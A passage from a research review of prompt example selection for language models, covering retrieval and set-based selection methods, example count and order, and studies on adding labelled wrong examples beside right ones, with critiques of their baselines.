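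Trained retrievers have had mixed results in later tests. In *Easier to Judge than to Find*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) compared three newer retrievers on five labelling tasks, with one example per label in each prompt. With Llama 3 8B, random examples averaged 73.3% and the trained retrievers between 71.5% and 73.6%. BM25, a formula that scores shared words and gives rare words more weight, reached 74.8%. With Qwen2.5 7B, all three trained retrievers beat random examples, by 0.6 to 2.5 points, but BM25 was still slightly ahead. The retrievers took 13 to 157 minutes of computing time to train.

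Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Selecting Demonstrations for Many-Shot In-Context Learning via Gradient Matching*, used EPR's vectors to build fixed sets of 128 examples for Llama 3 70B. Compared with random sets, these scored 5.8 points higher on turning spoken-style requests into formal commands and 12 points lower on MNLI. Fixed sets are a hard test for EPR, because Rubin and colleagues designed it to choose examples separately for each question.

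### Sets that cover the question

A method that scores each example separately ignores what the other examples already show. Suppose an assistant has to pay a roommate the amount named in her last email. The task has two parts, and three solved tasks cover them to different degrees (invented numbers):

| Solved task | Reading email | Sending a payment | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.1 | 1.0 |
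| B | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| C | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.8 |

Ranking examples by their individual totals picks A and B, which both show how to read email. Scoring the set instead means adding up its best figure for each part. A and B get 0.9 + 0.1 = 1.0, and A and C get 0.9 + 0.7 = 1.6. Set-BSR, a method from 2023, applies this idea with the words of the question as the parts. It adds one example at a time, choosing the one that raises the set's score most.

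Gupta, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging In-Context Learning for Language Model Agents*, tested whether choosing examples as a set helps agents, which are models that carry out a task in steps and read the result of each step. Their agent, GPT-4o, used simulated apps for email, payments and shopping. It completed 64.9% of tasks with two examples ranked separately and 65.8% with two chosen as a set. Each scenario had three variants, and the agent solved all three in 28 of 56 scenarios with separately ranked examples and in 30 with a set. The advantage is consistent with the argument for sets, but it is small.

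Kweon and colleagues' own method, TopicK, uses topics as the parts and also considers what the model already knows. It builds a list of topics from the pool, and GPT-4o marks the main topics of each example. A small network then learns to predict topics from a text's vector, so the method can estimate the topics of a new question without running a language model. The method also estimates the model's knowledge of each topic from the share of pool questions on it that the model answers correctly without examples. The relevance of example d to question x is

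r(x, d) = sum over topics t of need(x, t) × cover(d, t) ÷ knowledge(t)

After each choice, TopicK counts only the topics in an example that the chosen examples don't already cover. It also adds a term for ordinary similarity to the score.

One question asks for the name of organisms that mainly eat plants, with options including "omnivore", "herbivore" and "carnivore". The first example is about animals that eat other animals. A method that looks for the examples that most reduce the model's uncertainty then picks another question about carnivores. TopicK estimates the need for "omnivore" at 0.90 and for "herbivore" at 0.87, then divides each by a score for the model's knowledge of that topic (0.85 and 0.75). The results are 1.06 and 1.16, so herbivores take priority. With no examples, Llama 3.2 1B gave each token of the right answer an average probability of about 0.35. With TopicK's three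 examples, this rose to 0.73. The second of those examples states that herbivores eat plants, which nearly gives the answer, so much of the gain comes from added information and not from a better grasp of the task.

The table gives accuracy in per cent for Llama 3.1 8B with eight examples.

| Selection | Common sense | Science | QNLI | MNLI | Medicine | Law |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No examples | 64.7 | 91.9 | 53.7 | 44.1 | 58.3 | 87.4 |
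| Random | 63.5 | 92.0 | 72.8 | 46.4 | 59.2 | 93.6 |
| Nearest neighbours | 65.6 | 92.9 | 78.0 | 66.3 | 67.9 | 96.3 |
| Set-BSR | 67.5 | 94.4 | 79.6 | 67.8 | 68.9 | 97.4 |
| TopicK | 68.6 | 95.2 | 81.4 | 68.1 | 70.2 | 97.6 |

TopicK improves on nearest neighbours by 1.3 to 3.4 points. Kweon and colleagues justify the formula with Bayes' rule, but their derivation divides by how common a topic is, and they replace that with the model's accuracy on the topic. The formula is therefore a reasonable rule of thumb that works in practice. TopicK requires a labelled pool and running two models over all of it.

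### One set for every question

When a prompt contains 100 or more examples, choosing new ones for each question takes a lot of computation. If every prompt starts with the same examples, a provider can process them once, store the result and reuse it. Researchers usually chose the examples for such long prompts at random.

Zhang and colleagues choose examples by gradient matching, as if selecting training data. They place a few adjustable vectors before the question, where the examples would normally go, and use a small model to train those vectors on the whole training set. Each training example has a gradient, which describes how strongly and in which direction it pushes the vectors. They record the gradients at the start and after each of ten passes through the data, then look for the set of examples whose average gradient is closest to the average over all the training data. They build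 this set with a greedy search that adds one example at a time, then improve it with up to 32 swaps.

A simplified case, in which each example's push is a single number, shows why this favours variety. If four examples push by +4, +4, −2 and −2, the average is +1. Two examples that push by +4 average +4, while one of each kind averages +1, the same as all four.

On Qwen2.5 72B, the chosen sets of 128 examples averaged 58.1% over nine datasets, compared with 53.2% for random sets. Without MNLI, the gain shrank from 4.9 points to 3.1. On five commercial models, including GPT-4o mini and DeepSeek-V3, the gain was between 1.3 and 2.3 points. Choosing the examples took about four hours on eight GPUs for a dataset of 50,000.

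Zhang, Zhang and colleagues used gradients to estimate how well a prompt would work without running it. They run the model on one reference set of examples, then use the gradient there to predict its output for other sets. The prediction was within 1% of the true value in most of their tests. This makes it practical to score hundreds of random sets and rate each example by the average loss (a measure of error) of the sets that contain it. If the sets AB, AC and BC have losses of 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, example A averages 0.5, B averages 0.6 and C averages 0.7, so the method keeps A and B. On modular addition it scored 80.1%, against 66.9% for random examples. Like ranking by similarity, this method can't detect when two good examples repeat each other.

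### Judging random sets

Wang, Yang and colleagues propose DiSP, which draws random sets of examples and uses a lightweight classifier to predict whether each set will work for the question, rather than searching for the best set.

Training the selection method starts with running the language model on every training question with many random sets of examples, each containing one example per label in random order. The questions are then sorted into four difficulty groups by the share of sets that led to a right answer. A small router learns to predict a question's group from its text. For each of the three easier groups, a separate judge learns to predict whether a given set will lead to a right answer.

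For a new question, the router picks the group, and the judge checks random sets one at a time until it accepts one. For the two easiest groups, the judge is a small separate model, so the language model runs only once, on the accepted set. For the third group, the judge uses the language model's internal representations, so the language model must process every set checked. If the judge accepts none within a fixed number of tries, DiSP uses a random set and flags the question as risky. If a share r of random sets works, the chance that K tries include a working one is 1 − (1 − r)^K, which is 89% for r = 0.2 and K = 10, though the judge still has to identify the working set.

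DiSP averaged 77.6% with Llama 3 8B and 82.9% with Qwen2.5 7B, 2.8 and 2.4 points above BM25. Training and testing took 6.8 minutes on average, compared with 13.8 to 157.6 minutes for the trained selectors. The judges depend on how the researchers drew the sets, so a new pool or prompt format usually requires new training data. The method has so far handled only labelling tasks.

The sorting also shows how much selection can achieve. On film reviews with a five-point scale, the model failed about 40% of questions with nearly every random set of examples and answered most of the others correctly with nearly every set. The two middle groups, where the choice of examples matters most, made up 0.7% to 28% of questions, depending on the dataset and model. DiSP flagged only 2.2% of questions as risky. Most of these flags were correct, but it missed most of the questions that the model could not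 solve with random examples.

### Balance and order

In 2021, Tony Zhao and colleagues reported that GPT-3 favoured the label that appeared most often in the prompt and the label nearest the end. Eight examples can be arranged in 40,320 orders, and in 2022 Yao Lu and colleagues found that changing the order alone could move a model's accuracy from the best then known to the level of guessing.

Most later selection methods balance the labels by design. DiSP takes one example per label, and others cycle through the labels so that rare ones appear as often as common ones. Gradient matching produces balanced sets without an explicit balancing step. Zhang, Li and colleagues measured how far the mix of labels in each chosen set differed from the mix in the test data, where 0 means no difference. On five-point film reviews, gradient matching scored 0.006 and random selection 0.020, while an older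 method that picks the examples most indicative of the task scored 4.05. The older method did 8.8 points worse than random selection with Qwen2.5 72B but 2.9 points better with Llama 3 70B. A different small model chose the examples in each case, so the sets may not have been equally unbalanced.

Order seems to matter less for stronger models. GPT-4 was almost perfect on the Repetitive Algebra test, where the last example biases GPT-3 towards the wrong answer. In *The Few-shot Dilemma*, Tang, Tuncel and colleagues (2025) shuffled the order of randomly chosen examples and found that these examples still did worse on average than ones chosen for similarity. They tested this on one task, classifying software requirements, and did not look for the best or worst order.

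### How many examples to use

Brown and colleagues used as many examples as would fit into GPT-3's input. Current models can take hundreds, and Tang and colleagues tested whether more is still better. They gave seven models up to 160 examples, chosen for the words they shared with the text to be classified and balanced across classes. One task was to decide whether a software requirement describes a function or a quality such as security. The other was to sort requirements into 12 classes.

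| Model | Two classes, larger dataset | Twelve classes |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Declined after a peak | No marked drop |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Declined after a peak | No marked drop |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Levelled off | Still gaining at 160 |
| Mistral 7B | Kept gaining | Steady overall, but rose and fell on rare classes |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Declined after a peak | Declined sharply |
| Gemma 3 4B | Declined after a peak | Declined sharply |
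| Llama 3.2 3B | Declined from the start | Declined sharply |

On the two-class task, performance peaked at about 5 to 20 examples, and most of the declines after that were slow. The smallest model had trouble reading long prompts, and with more than 20 examples it gave every requirement the same label or guessed. GPT-4o's performance declined on one task but not the other, so a single limit on the number of examples for each model would not fit these results.

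When Tang and colleagues relabelled the 12-class data to match a newer industry standard, every model reached its best performance with fewer examples. They suggest that the new labels agreed better with what the models had learned in training. A model that already tends to follow the intended rule needs few examples of it, and more examples lengthen the prompt without adding information.

Longer prompts also give mixed results. When Zhang, Li and colleagues went from 128 to 1,024 examples with Qwen2.5 72B, accuracy on MNLI fell from 77.3% to 58.9% even with their own selection method. Accuracy on turning calendar requests into formal commands rose from 40.2% to 52.8%. The researchers conclude that tasks with open-ended answers gain more from extra examples. With 1,024 examples, careful selection beat random selection by only 0.1 to 3.9 points.

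Reasoning models may do best with no examples. Wang, Liang and colleagues found that giving them similar solved problems lowered accuracy on AIME and GPQA Diamond, and that three examples lowered it more than one.

### Where examples still help

Gupta and colleagues compared ways of choosing examples for a GPT-4o agent. To collect solved tasks, they had the agent attempt the training tasks repeatedly, using its earlier successes as examples. Automatic tests confirmed that it solved 141 of 147. In the main test, the agent completed 35.1% of tasks with no example, 50.6% with one fixed solution written by a person, 58.9% with a random solution of its own, and 64.0% with the solution to the most similar task. On harder tasks that involved unfamiliar apps, it completed 38.7% with two selected solutions and 33.6% with the fixed one.

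Each complete solution adds roughly 100,000 tokens to the processing for a task, so the researchers also tried short excerpts. At each step, they searched the stored solutions for a moment when the agent had written a similar thought, and put that excerpt at the end of the prompt for that step only. The excerpts added very little processing and usually helped, though less than whole solutions. GPT-4o is a 2024 model, and a newer one may start from a much higher score.

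Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) edited pictures to contradict what a vision-language model would expect, for instance by giving a peacock three legs (*In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors*). Without examples, a model often answers that the peacock has two legs. The researchers then added 16 examples of the same task to the prompt, with balanced answers and, where possible, half of them from edited pictures.

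The largest model, Qwen3-VL with 235 billion weights, gained 27.2 points on the edited pictures and 2.9 on ordinary ones. If the examples had taught only the answer format, scores on both kinds should have risen about equally. Models of roughly 30 billion weights from five families gained between 9.7 and 30.3 points on the two kinds together. The 4- and 8-billion-weight versions of Qwen3-VL gained less, and shuffling the labels in their examples made little difference, which suggests that these models barely used the examples' content.

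With the examples, the two largest Qwen3-VL models got 6 to 7 points worse at counting legs in ordinary pictures. The examples had no reliable effect on counting 8 to 16 simple shapes, and they lowered accuracy for 10 and 15 shapes. Wang, Wu and colleagues conclude that examples can lead a model to use an ability it already has but don't give it a new one.

### Useful examples and easy copies

The cosine formula compares only inputs, so the colour-menu message ranks first for the login question whatever its label is. Training a retriever on the model's results doesn't solve this. EPR favours examples that raise the probability of the right answer, and an example with the same answer can do that just because the model copies it. The retriever may therefore learn to pick examples whose answers the model can copy.

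Wang and Jia consider this a benefit, since an example from the right class gives the model phrasing and cues to "copy or analogize from". Their view is reasonable when similar requests nearly always share a label, but not when similar requests have different labels, as with the reminder and the timer.

DiSP and gradient matching avoid much of the risk because they do not look for examples close to the question, but they also lose the benefits a close example can bring. Zhang, Li and colleagues combined 128 fixed examples with the question's four nearest neighbours, placed last, and this did better than either kind alone on most datasets. But this order puts the examples that are easiest to copy directly before the question, where GPT-3's preference for recent answers was strongest.

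## How wrong examples are added beside right ones, and what they gain

The selection methods described so far use only right answers, and supporters of contrastive examples think this leaves out something useful. Chia and colleagues argue that an ordinary reasoning example gives the model steps to imitate but doesn't show which mistakes to avoid. Each step in a reasoning chain builds on earlier ones, so one mistake can spoil the rest. *Failures Are the Stepping Stones to Success* compares wrong answers to a student's log of failed exercises, which shows the student what to practise.

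When a question has a single right answer, showing a wrong answer beside it adds little logically. If the prompt labels the colour-menu message ROUTINE, that already implies URGENT is wrong and makes any rule that gives URGENT for that message less likely. The wrong answer could still help by drawing attention to a mistake the model would otherwise make. A wrong answer adds more information when many answers are acceptable. For example, one friendly reply to a customer doesn't show which of its features matter, and an unfriendly reply to the same customer helps narrow them down.

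### Scrambled chains as wrong examples

Chia and colleagues build their wrong reasoning chains automatically. They use a program to find the numbers, equations and names of people in a right chain, then shuffle these at random and leave the surrounding words in place.

In the example about James, who writes a three-page letter to two friends twice a week, the right chain has three steps. One friend gets 3 × 2 = 6 pages a week, both friends together get 6 × 2 = 12, and the total for the year is 12 × 52 = 624. After the shuffle, the weekly figure for one friend is 12 × 52 = 624, the weekly figure for both is 3 × 2 = 6, and the total for the year is 6 × 2 = 12. Each calculation is still correct, but the calculations no longer match the sentences around them, and the first one uses a 12 that no earlier step has produced. The prompt labels this chain "Wrong Explanation", and a new question follows.

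Chia and colleagues tested the method in 2023 on GPT-3.5-Turbo, with four examples per prompt and at most 500 questions per dataset. The table shows the percentage of correct answers. The first five datasets contain maths problems, and the last two contain questions that require combining several facts.

| Dataset | Examples with answers only | Examples with right chains | Examples with right and wrong chains |
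|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 27.4 | 69.2 | 79.0 |
| AQuA | 29.5 | 53.5 | 57.5 |
| GSM-Hard | 11.2 | 33.8 | 44.2 |
| SVAMP | 69.3 | 67.2 | 81.6 |
| ASDiv | 75.8 | 70.8 | 84.4 |
| Bamboogle | 12.0 | 40.8 | 56.8 |
| StrategyQA | 59.4 | 55.8 | 66.2 |

Contrastive prompts, which add wrong chains to right ones, gained between 4 and 16 points over right chains alone. The gain was usually larger when the model answered each question several times and its most frequent answer was used. With this method, the contrastive prompt reached 86.2% on GSM8K, compared with 71.0% for right chains alone.

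The baseline looks weak, though. On SVAMP, ASDiv and StrategyQA, examples with correct reasoning chains did worse than examples with no chains at all. The gain over the better of these two ordinary prompts is 8.6 points on ASDiv, down from 13.6, and 6.8 points on StrategyQA, down from 10.4.

Other researchers also got higher scores from GPT-3.5-Turbo with ordinary prompts. *Large Language Models are Contrastive Reasoners* (Yao, 2024) reports 81.0% on SVAMP with right chains only, almost exactly what Chia and colleagues reached with wrong chains added. *Failures Are the Stepping Stones to Success* reports 78.3% on GSM8K and 66.1% on StrategyQA with no examples, only an instruction to think step by step. These comparisons are rough because the model versions and test questions differ. But on these three datasets the contrastive prompt did about as well as a decent ordinary prompt in another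 paper, which suggests that part of its gain came from making up for a poor ordinary prompt.

The contrastive prompt also contained about twice as much worked reasoning. Chia and colleagues kept the number of examples constant but not their length, so their main comparison can't separate the effect of the errors from the effect of the extra text.

### The type of mistake

Before settling on shuffled numbers, Chia and colleagues compared five kinds of wrong chain, using the same model and four examples.

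| Wrong chain beside the right one | GSM8K | Bamboogle | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 69.2 | 40.8 | 55.0 |
| Coherent but mistaken reasoning | 76.0 | 45.6 | 60.8 |
| Numbers or names in the wrong order | 79.6 | 53.6 | 66.6 |
| Words in the wrong order | 78.8 | 52.8 | 65.8 |
| Unrelated numbers or names | 79.8 | 48.8 | 64.3 |
| Unrelated words | 80.2 | 49.6 | 64.9 |

Coherent but mistaken reasoning helped least. This casts doubt on the idea that the model learns which mistakes to avoid, because coherent mistakes are the kind it is most likely to make. On GSM8K, the best result came from wrong chains like the one about Patricia's hair, which a model is unlikely to produce for a question about chocolates. Yao similarly criticizes the shuffled chains because they may not match the errors that models make on their own.

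The ranking rests on small samples. Bamboogle has 125 questions, so the gap between coherent mistakes and shuffled names is ten questions. If the ranking is real, a likely explanation is that an absurd chain marked as wrong makes the order and relevance of the right chain stand out. Wang and colleagues found in 2022 that models copy those two features from their examples.

Mistakes may work differently in training than in prompts. *Not All Negative Samples Are Equal* (2026) cites a 2025 result in which near misses gave a model a much stronger learning signal than random errors.

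### Real mistakes, with and without explanations

Alazraki and colleagues collected genuine errors by having older or smaller models, such as Llama 2 with 7 billion weights, answer training questions and keeping the first eight wrong answers. They put each wrong answer in the prompt between its question and a right answer. A second version of the prompt added GPT-4's explanation of each error and how to correct it. A third contained only the questions and right answers.

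The researchers tried all three prompts on seven models and four sets of maths problems. The table gives the percentage of new problems solved on the two easier sets, averaged over five runs.

| Model | GSM8K: right only | GSM8K: wrong and right | GSM8K: with explanations | ASDiv: right only | ASDiv: wrong and right | ASDiv: with explanations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 91.8 | 93.3 | 92.8 | 90.8 | 91.1 | 91.5 |
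| Command R | 63.1 | 60.5 | 56.7 | 77.6 | 70.1 | 69.6 |
| Command R+ | 69.7 | 79.9 | 76.0 | 81.7 | 85.3 | 83.9 |
| Command R Refresh | 78.9 | 79.2 | 75.9 | 84.5 | 84.8 | 80.9 |
| Command R+ Refresh | 75.6 | 86.3 | 82.0 | 89.4 | 90.4 | 89.9 |
| Titan Text G1 Express | 29.7 | 34.7 | 33.2 | 61.2 | 62.8 | 61.1 |
| WizardLM | 91.3 | 91.5 | 91.5 | 90.9 | 90.6 | 91.4 |

Across all four problem sets, wrong answers without explanations raised the share of problems solved by 1.6 points on average. The two Command R+ models gained more than 10 points each on GSM8K, which accounts for nearly half of the total gain. Llama 3 70B gained between 0.3 and 4.5 points. Command R, with 35 billion weights, scored lower on three of the four sets, including a drop of 7.5 points on ASDiv.

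Alazraki and colleagues also tested whether the longer prompt explained the gains. They raised the number of right examples from eight to fourteen, which made the prompt about as long as the one with eight wrong and eight right answers. On GSM8K, Command R+ rose from 69.7% to 77.2% with the six extra right examples, and its Refresh version rose from 75.6% to 85.2%. Extra right examples account for most of the two largest gains. Command R, Command R Refresh and WizardLM solved slightly more GSM8K problems with fourteen right examples than with the mixed prompt.

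The paper's overall results are more favourable, with prompts that included wrong answers beating the fourteen right examples in over 80% of comparisons. Those comparisons include other tasks, such as judging whether a given answer is right and correcting a wrong one. Wrong answers helped most with correcting, where Command R's success rate on GSM8K rose from 17.2% to 31.1%. This is not very surprising, because an example made of a question, a wrong answer and a right answer already shows the model a correction, while the prompts with only right answers never did.

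Explaining the errors rarely helped, and prompts without explanations did better in 88% of comparisons. To test whether the models could work out the explanations themselves, the researchers had them judge answers to GSM8K problems and give reasons. Four experts, who did not know which prompt had produced each reason, rated 300 of the reasons as poor (0), fair (1) or good (2). The average rating was 0.68 when the prompt contained only right answers, 0.98 when it also contained wrong answers, and 1.01 when it also explained the errors.

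One of the problems involves two aquariums with the same number of fish, one with 4 snails and the other with 32. The difference in snails, 28, is twice the total number of fish, so each aquarium has 7 fish. The answer to be judged only called the number of fish x and didn't solve for it. When the examples had only right answers, a model judged this answer correct and made up a result of 14 fish per aquarium. When the examples included both wrong and right answers, a model identified that the final calculation was missing.

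### Extracting facts from sentences

In information extraction, the answer is a list of names or of relations between names. The list can be partly right, so a wrong example can show a typical omission.

Mo, Liu and colleagues (2024) write the prompts in *C-ICL* as program code. One example uses a sentence about Harrington teaching at Harvard University and the National War College. The first answer lists only Harvard as an employer. A comment marks this answer as wrong, and the complete answer follows.

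To find errors like this, Mo and colleagues ran the model three times on each training sentence, took the answer with the most votes and scored it with F1, a measure that combines precision (the share of extracted items that are right) with recall (the share of right items that the model extracted):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

For Harrington, precision is 1 and recall is 0.5, so F1 is 1 ÷ 1.5, or about 0.67. The method selects wrong answers with a high F1, meaning near misses. In Mo and colleagues' tests, these worked better than wrong answers picked at random.

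On CoNLL04, a standard relation extraction dataset, CodeLlama with 7 billion weights reached an F1 of 53.3% with this method, against 29.4% with CodeIE, an earlier code-style method that used no wrong examples. Part of that gap may come from other differences between the methods. In a cleaner test, Mo and colleagues removed only the wrong examples from their prompt, and scores fell by varying amounts for all three sizes of CodeLlama. When they replaced more of the right examples with wrong ones in a prompt of fixed size, scores first rose and then fluctuated. They suggest that too many wrong examples blur the distinction between right and wrong.

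The wrong examples didn't reduce every type of error either. The number of extracted names that didn't occur in the sentence fell from 492 with CodeIE to 273 on CoNLL04, but it rose from 2,303 to 2,549 on ACE04, a harder dataset in which names can contain other names.

*LC-ICL* (2026) replaces the near misses with errors on sentences similar to the question. The method runs a Llama model on 2,500 training sentences, and a DeepSeek model sorts its errors into fixed types, such as "Correct entities, incorrect relation". The prompt for a new sentence contains the most similar right example and the most similar error with its type. In one case, the model given only a right example found the names Sony and Akio Morita but got the relation between them wrong. It got the relation right when the prompt included an error of the matching type.

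The table gives F1 scores, in per cent, for Llama 3.3 70B. The first five datasets test relations and the last three test names.

| Dataset | No example | One right example | One right and one labelled wrong example |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoNLL04 | 7.0 | 48.4 | 50.7 |
| NYT10 | 6.3 | 27.8 | 42.0 |
| NYT11 | 6.6 | 23.0 | 34.2 |
| SciERC | 2.8 | 9.4 | 12.2 |
| ADE | 0.7 | 49.6 | 54.1 |
| ACE04 | 24.7 | 37.2 | 44.5 |
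| ACE05 | 24.1 | 39.0 | 44.6 |
| NCBI | 40.4 | 38.2 | 56.4 |

The gains range from 2 to 18 points. Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters also gained on all eight sets, though on NCBI it still did better with no examples.

This gain is hard to credit entirely to the errors, because the wrong example comes with its correct answer, so the longer prompt contains two right answers and the shorter one only one. A single example raised the score on ADE from 0.7% to 49.6%, so the model clearly needed to see what an answer should look like. A second right example might have helped as much as the corrected error, but the comparison does not include a prompt with two right examples.

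The paper's other tests favour short labels over explanations. Labels with the error type scored 12.2 points higher than a one-sentence explanation of the error on CoNLL04 and 9.4 higher on NYT10, but 2.6 lower on ADE, which has only one kind of relation. Adding definitions of the labels lowered scores on names by more than 4 points on average. These results agree with Alazraki and colleagues' finding that explanations add little, although the tasks are very different.

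*The Value of Being Wrong* (2026) picks errors in a third way, for questions about images. The model first answers the new question without examples. The method then looks for past questions that the model got wrong by giving a similar answer, and adds them to the prompt as "tricky examples" with their correct answers. If the first guess is "wolf", the prompt would contain images of animals that the model had previously mistaken for wolves. The errors therefore resemble the mistake the model may be about to make, even if the images look quite different.

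### Style and preference

When people want a certain tone, a wrong example can clarify what a right one leaves open. Gao and Das (2024), in *Customizing Language Model Responses with Contrastive In-Context Learning*, took questions from a cooking site and a Reddit forum and used the highest-rated reply as the good example and the lowest-rated as the bad one. The bad reply may contain no errors, since the ratings reflect what readers liked. In the fullest version of the method, the model also describes how the two replies differ before it writes its own.

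Gao and Das compared one such pair with two good examples, so the prompts were similar in length. GPT-4 graded the replies on a scale from 0 to 1. On the Reddit questions, the contrastive pair raised ChatGPT's score from 0.583 to 0.690 and GPT-4's from 0.590 to 0.665. Both models gained about 0.03 on the cooking questions. The grader had also seen pairs of good and bad replies, so it may have favoured the features that the contrastive prompts emphasised. Its scores correlated only moderately with human ratings, at 0.58 for Reddit and 0.65 for the cooking site.

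A task that can be checked mechanically gives firmer evidence. The model had to write a sentence containing five given words, and the bad examples were its own failed attempts. GPT-4 succeeded 90.0% of the time with two good examples, 92.3% with one good and one bad example, and 94.3% when it also described the difference between them. ChatGPT improved from 81.0% to 87.2% with the full method.

When used as bad examples, replies that the model wrote without seeing any examples worked about as well as low-rated human ones, and slightly better on Reddit. Gao and Das explain that people often vote a reply down because it is rude, a fault that these models rarely have. The models' own replies show their usual fault, a bland, impersonal style.

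### Principles and better right examples

Wrong answers can also improve a prompt without appearing in it. LEAP, the method in *In-Context Principle Learning from Mistakes* (Zhang, Madaan and colleagues, 2024), turns them into written advice. It starts with the few right examples that an ordinary prompt would contain. The model answers each example's question 15 times without help, and LEAP keeps the wrong answers. The model then compares each wrong answer with the right one and writes a principle for avoiding the error. In one version, it also condenses all the principles into about five. The final prompt contains the principles and the original right examples.

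In one example, the model had to find the logarithm of 9 to base 1/3, which is the power that turns 1/3 into 9. It answered 2 instead of −2. From such errors, the model derived principles, including the advice to calculate the powers of the base carefully. The new question was the logarithm of 125√5 to base √5. Since 125√5 = 5^(7/2) and √5 = 5^(1/2), the answer is 7. With ordinary examples, the model stopped at 7/2, but with the principles it got 7.

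The largest gain was GPT-4's on DROP, a test of reading and arithmetic, where accuracy rose from 72.1% to 79.6%. On HotpotQA, whose questions need facts from several places, GPT-4 rose from 36.4% to 39.7%. Gains in maths were small, with GPT-4 going from 93.6% to 94.2% on GSM8K and from 63.5% to 64.5% on MATH. Gemini Pro, however, fell from 28.3% to 23.7% on HotpotQA with the full list of principles, and GPT-4-turbo fell from 83.4% to 80.0% on DROP with the condensed list. Zhang and colleagues blame Gemini's loss on principles that were correct but wordy and too closely tied to the examples.

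In early tests with open models, LEAP brought no gain. The models wrote sensible principles but then failed to follow them. *Not All Negative Samples Are Equal* similarly predicts that wrong examples in general will do less in prompts for models that are weak at following instructions and reasoning.

*Failures Are the Stepping Stones to Success* uses errors only to find right examples. For each new question, the method finds a similar one the model previously got wrong, then adds to the prompt the solved question most similar to the missed question. The paper tested two versions on GPT-3.5-Turbo with two examples per prompt. One combines an example found this way with the right example most similar to the new question, and the other uses two found this way.

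Compared with two random right examples, the first version gained at most 2.1 points on seven datasets and lost 0.5 on one. The second gained 7.3 points on a puzzle that involves joining the last letters of words, but lost 1.9 on simple sums. The paper reports the best result on every dataset by counting whichever version did better there. When the researchers used six examples and varied how many came from errors, accuracy showed no steady trend, which suggests that chance explains much of the difference.

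### Asking for a wrong answer

Yao's method has the model write the wrong answer itself, instead of putting a wrong example in the prompt. The prompt ends with "Let's give a correct and a wrong answer", and the model writes both. A second prompt asks for the final answer based on that text. The table gives GPT-4's accuracy in per cent with no examples in the prompt.

| Task | Plain question | "Let's think step by step" | "Let's give a correct and a wrong answer" |
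|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 35.9 | 90.9 | 88.8 |
| AQuA | 41.3 | 70.1 | 62.2 |
| SVAMP | 86.4 | 90.4 | 91.5 |
| CommonsenseQA | 82.9 | 78.3 | 83.5 |
| StrategyQA | 64.8 | 69.8 | 73.4 |
| Tracking shuffled objects | 40.7 | 93.1 | 44.4 |
| Joining last letters | 5.0 | 90.2 | 23.4 |
| Coin flips | 36.6 | 98.6 | 33.2 |

The abstract highlights a rise in accuracy from 35.9% to 88.8% on GSM8K. But the model also writes out its working when asked for a right and a wrong answer, and the step-by-step instruction raised accuracy slightly more on that dataset. Asking for a wrong answer as well beat the step-by-step instruction only on questions with few steps, and did far worse on puzzles that need careful tracking.

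Yao attributes the method's success to "contrastive thinking", in which the model decides which answer is right and which is wrong before writing them. This is hard to confirm because the model usually writes the correct answer first, before there is a wrong answer to compare it with. When Yao told the model to write the wrong answer first, accuracy rose from 62.2% to 69.3% on AQuA but fell from 88.8% to 86.1% on GSM8K. The instruction "Let's give a correct answer" alone reached 71.7% on AQuA, higher than with either order, but only 75.9% on GSM8K.

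Also, some of the supposedly wrong answers were right. Yao checked 240 responses by hand, 120 of them to problems the method had failed to solve. In 23 of those 120, the answer the model had labeled wrong was correct.

### Tests without a gain

*Failures Are the Stepping Stones to Success* includes a contrastive prompt among its baselines. For each question, the prompt contained the most similar right example and the most similar wrong one, with instructions to learn from the first and avoid the mistakes in the second. On GPT-3.5-Turbo, this prompt scored 2 to 8 points lower than one with two random right examples on all seven datasets. On GSM8K, it scored 71.7%, compared with 77.7% for the random right examples.

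Some of that loss comes from choosing examples by similarity, because two similar right examples also did worse than two random ones on six of the datasets. Replacing the second similar right example with a wrong one changed nothing on three datasets and lowered the score by 1.3 to 4.2 points on the other four. Unlike in Chia and colleagues' design, the wrong answer belonged to a different question from the right one, so the model could not compare them step by step.

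*Corrective In-Context Learning* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2025) found no gain even when the prompt showed both the wrong and the right answer to the same question. It tested four models with 6 to 8 billion weights on 17 labelling datasets. Each of the eight examples contained a text, the model's predicted label and the correct label. For instance, the model had labelled "Oh, great, another Monday" positive, and the correction was negative. The model then received a new text with its own first prediction and had to give the correct label.

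When the model's predictions in the examples were all correct, the method matched the accuracy of an ordinary prompt. Accuracy fell as the share of corrected errors rose, and the loss was statistically significant from 25% upwards. A few trials with a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 gave similar results. Each corrected example also shows a predicted label being changed, so a model may learn to change labels rather than learn the reason for the correction. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense say only that the corrections confuse the model. They also found that ordinary right examples chosen because the model had got them wrong did no better than other right examples, which goes against the idea that hard cases make better examples.

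*When Silence Is Golden* (2026) tested prompts meant to make a model reply "No Answer" when a text doesn't contain the information. With Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a prompt with only right examples did almost as well as one with both right and wrong ones. A prompt with only wrong examples made the model decline more questions it should have answered.

None of these experiments on marked wrong examples uses a leading model of 2026. *LC-ICL* is among the newest, and its models date from 2024. *Pigeonholing* (2026) includes Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, but it tests wrong replies earlier in a conversation and mistakes by the user, not worked examples that are labelled wrong and corrected. Llama 3 70B and WizardLM solved more than 91% of GSM8K problems with right examples only, and adding wrong answers to the prompt raised their scores by 1.5 and 0.2 points, respectively. Stronger models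 have even less room to improve on such tests, so harder tasks are needed to show whether the method still helps them.

### The comparison with human learners

Most of these papers appeal to the way people learn from mistakes. Yao cites a 2009 article by the psychologists Henry Roediger and Bridgid Finn, which is mainly about the benefit of guessing an answer before learning the right one. Any mistake made in guessing is the learner's own, so a closer match for a contrastive example is a worked solution that contains someone else's error.

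In 2007, Cornelia Große and Alexander Renkl gave students worked probability problems, some with errors. Students who already knew the subject fairly well did better on unfamiliar problems after studying a mix of correct and incorrect solutions. Those who knew little benefited from the mix only when the researchers highlighted the errors. In 2012, Kelley Durkin and Bethany Rittle-Johnson found a clearer advantage with schoolchildren studying decimals, who learned more from comparing incorrect examples with correct ones than from comparing only correct ones.

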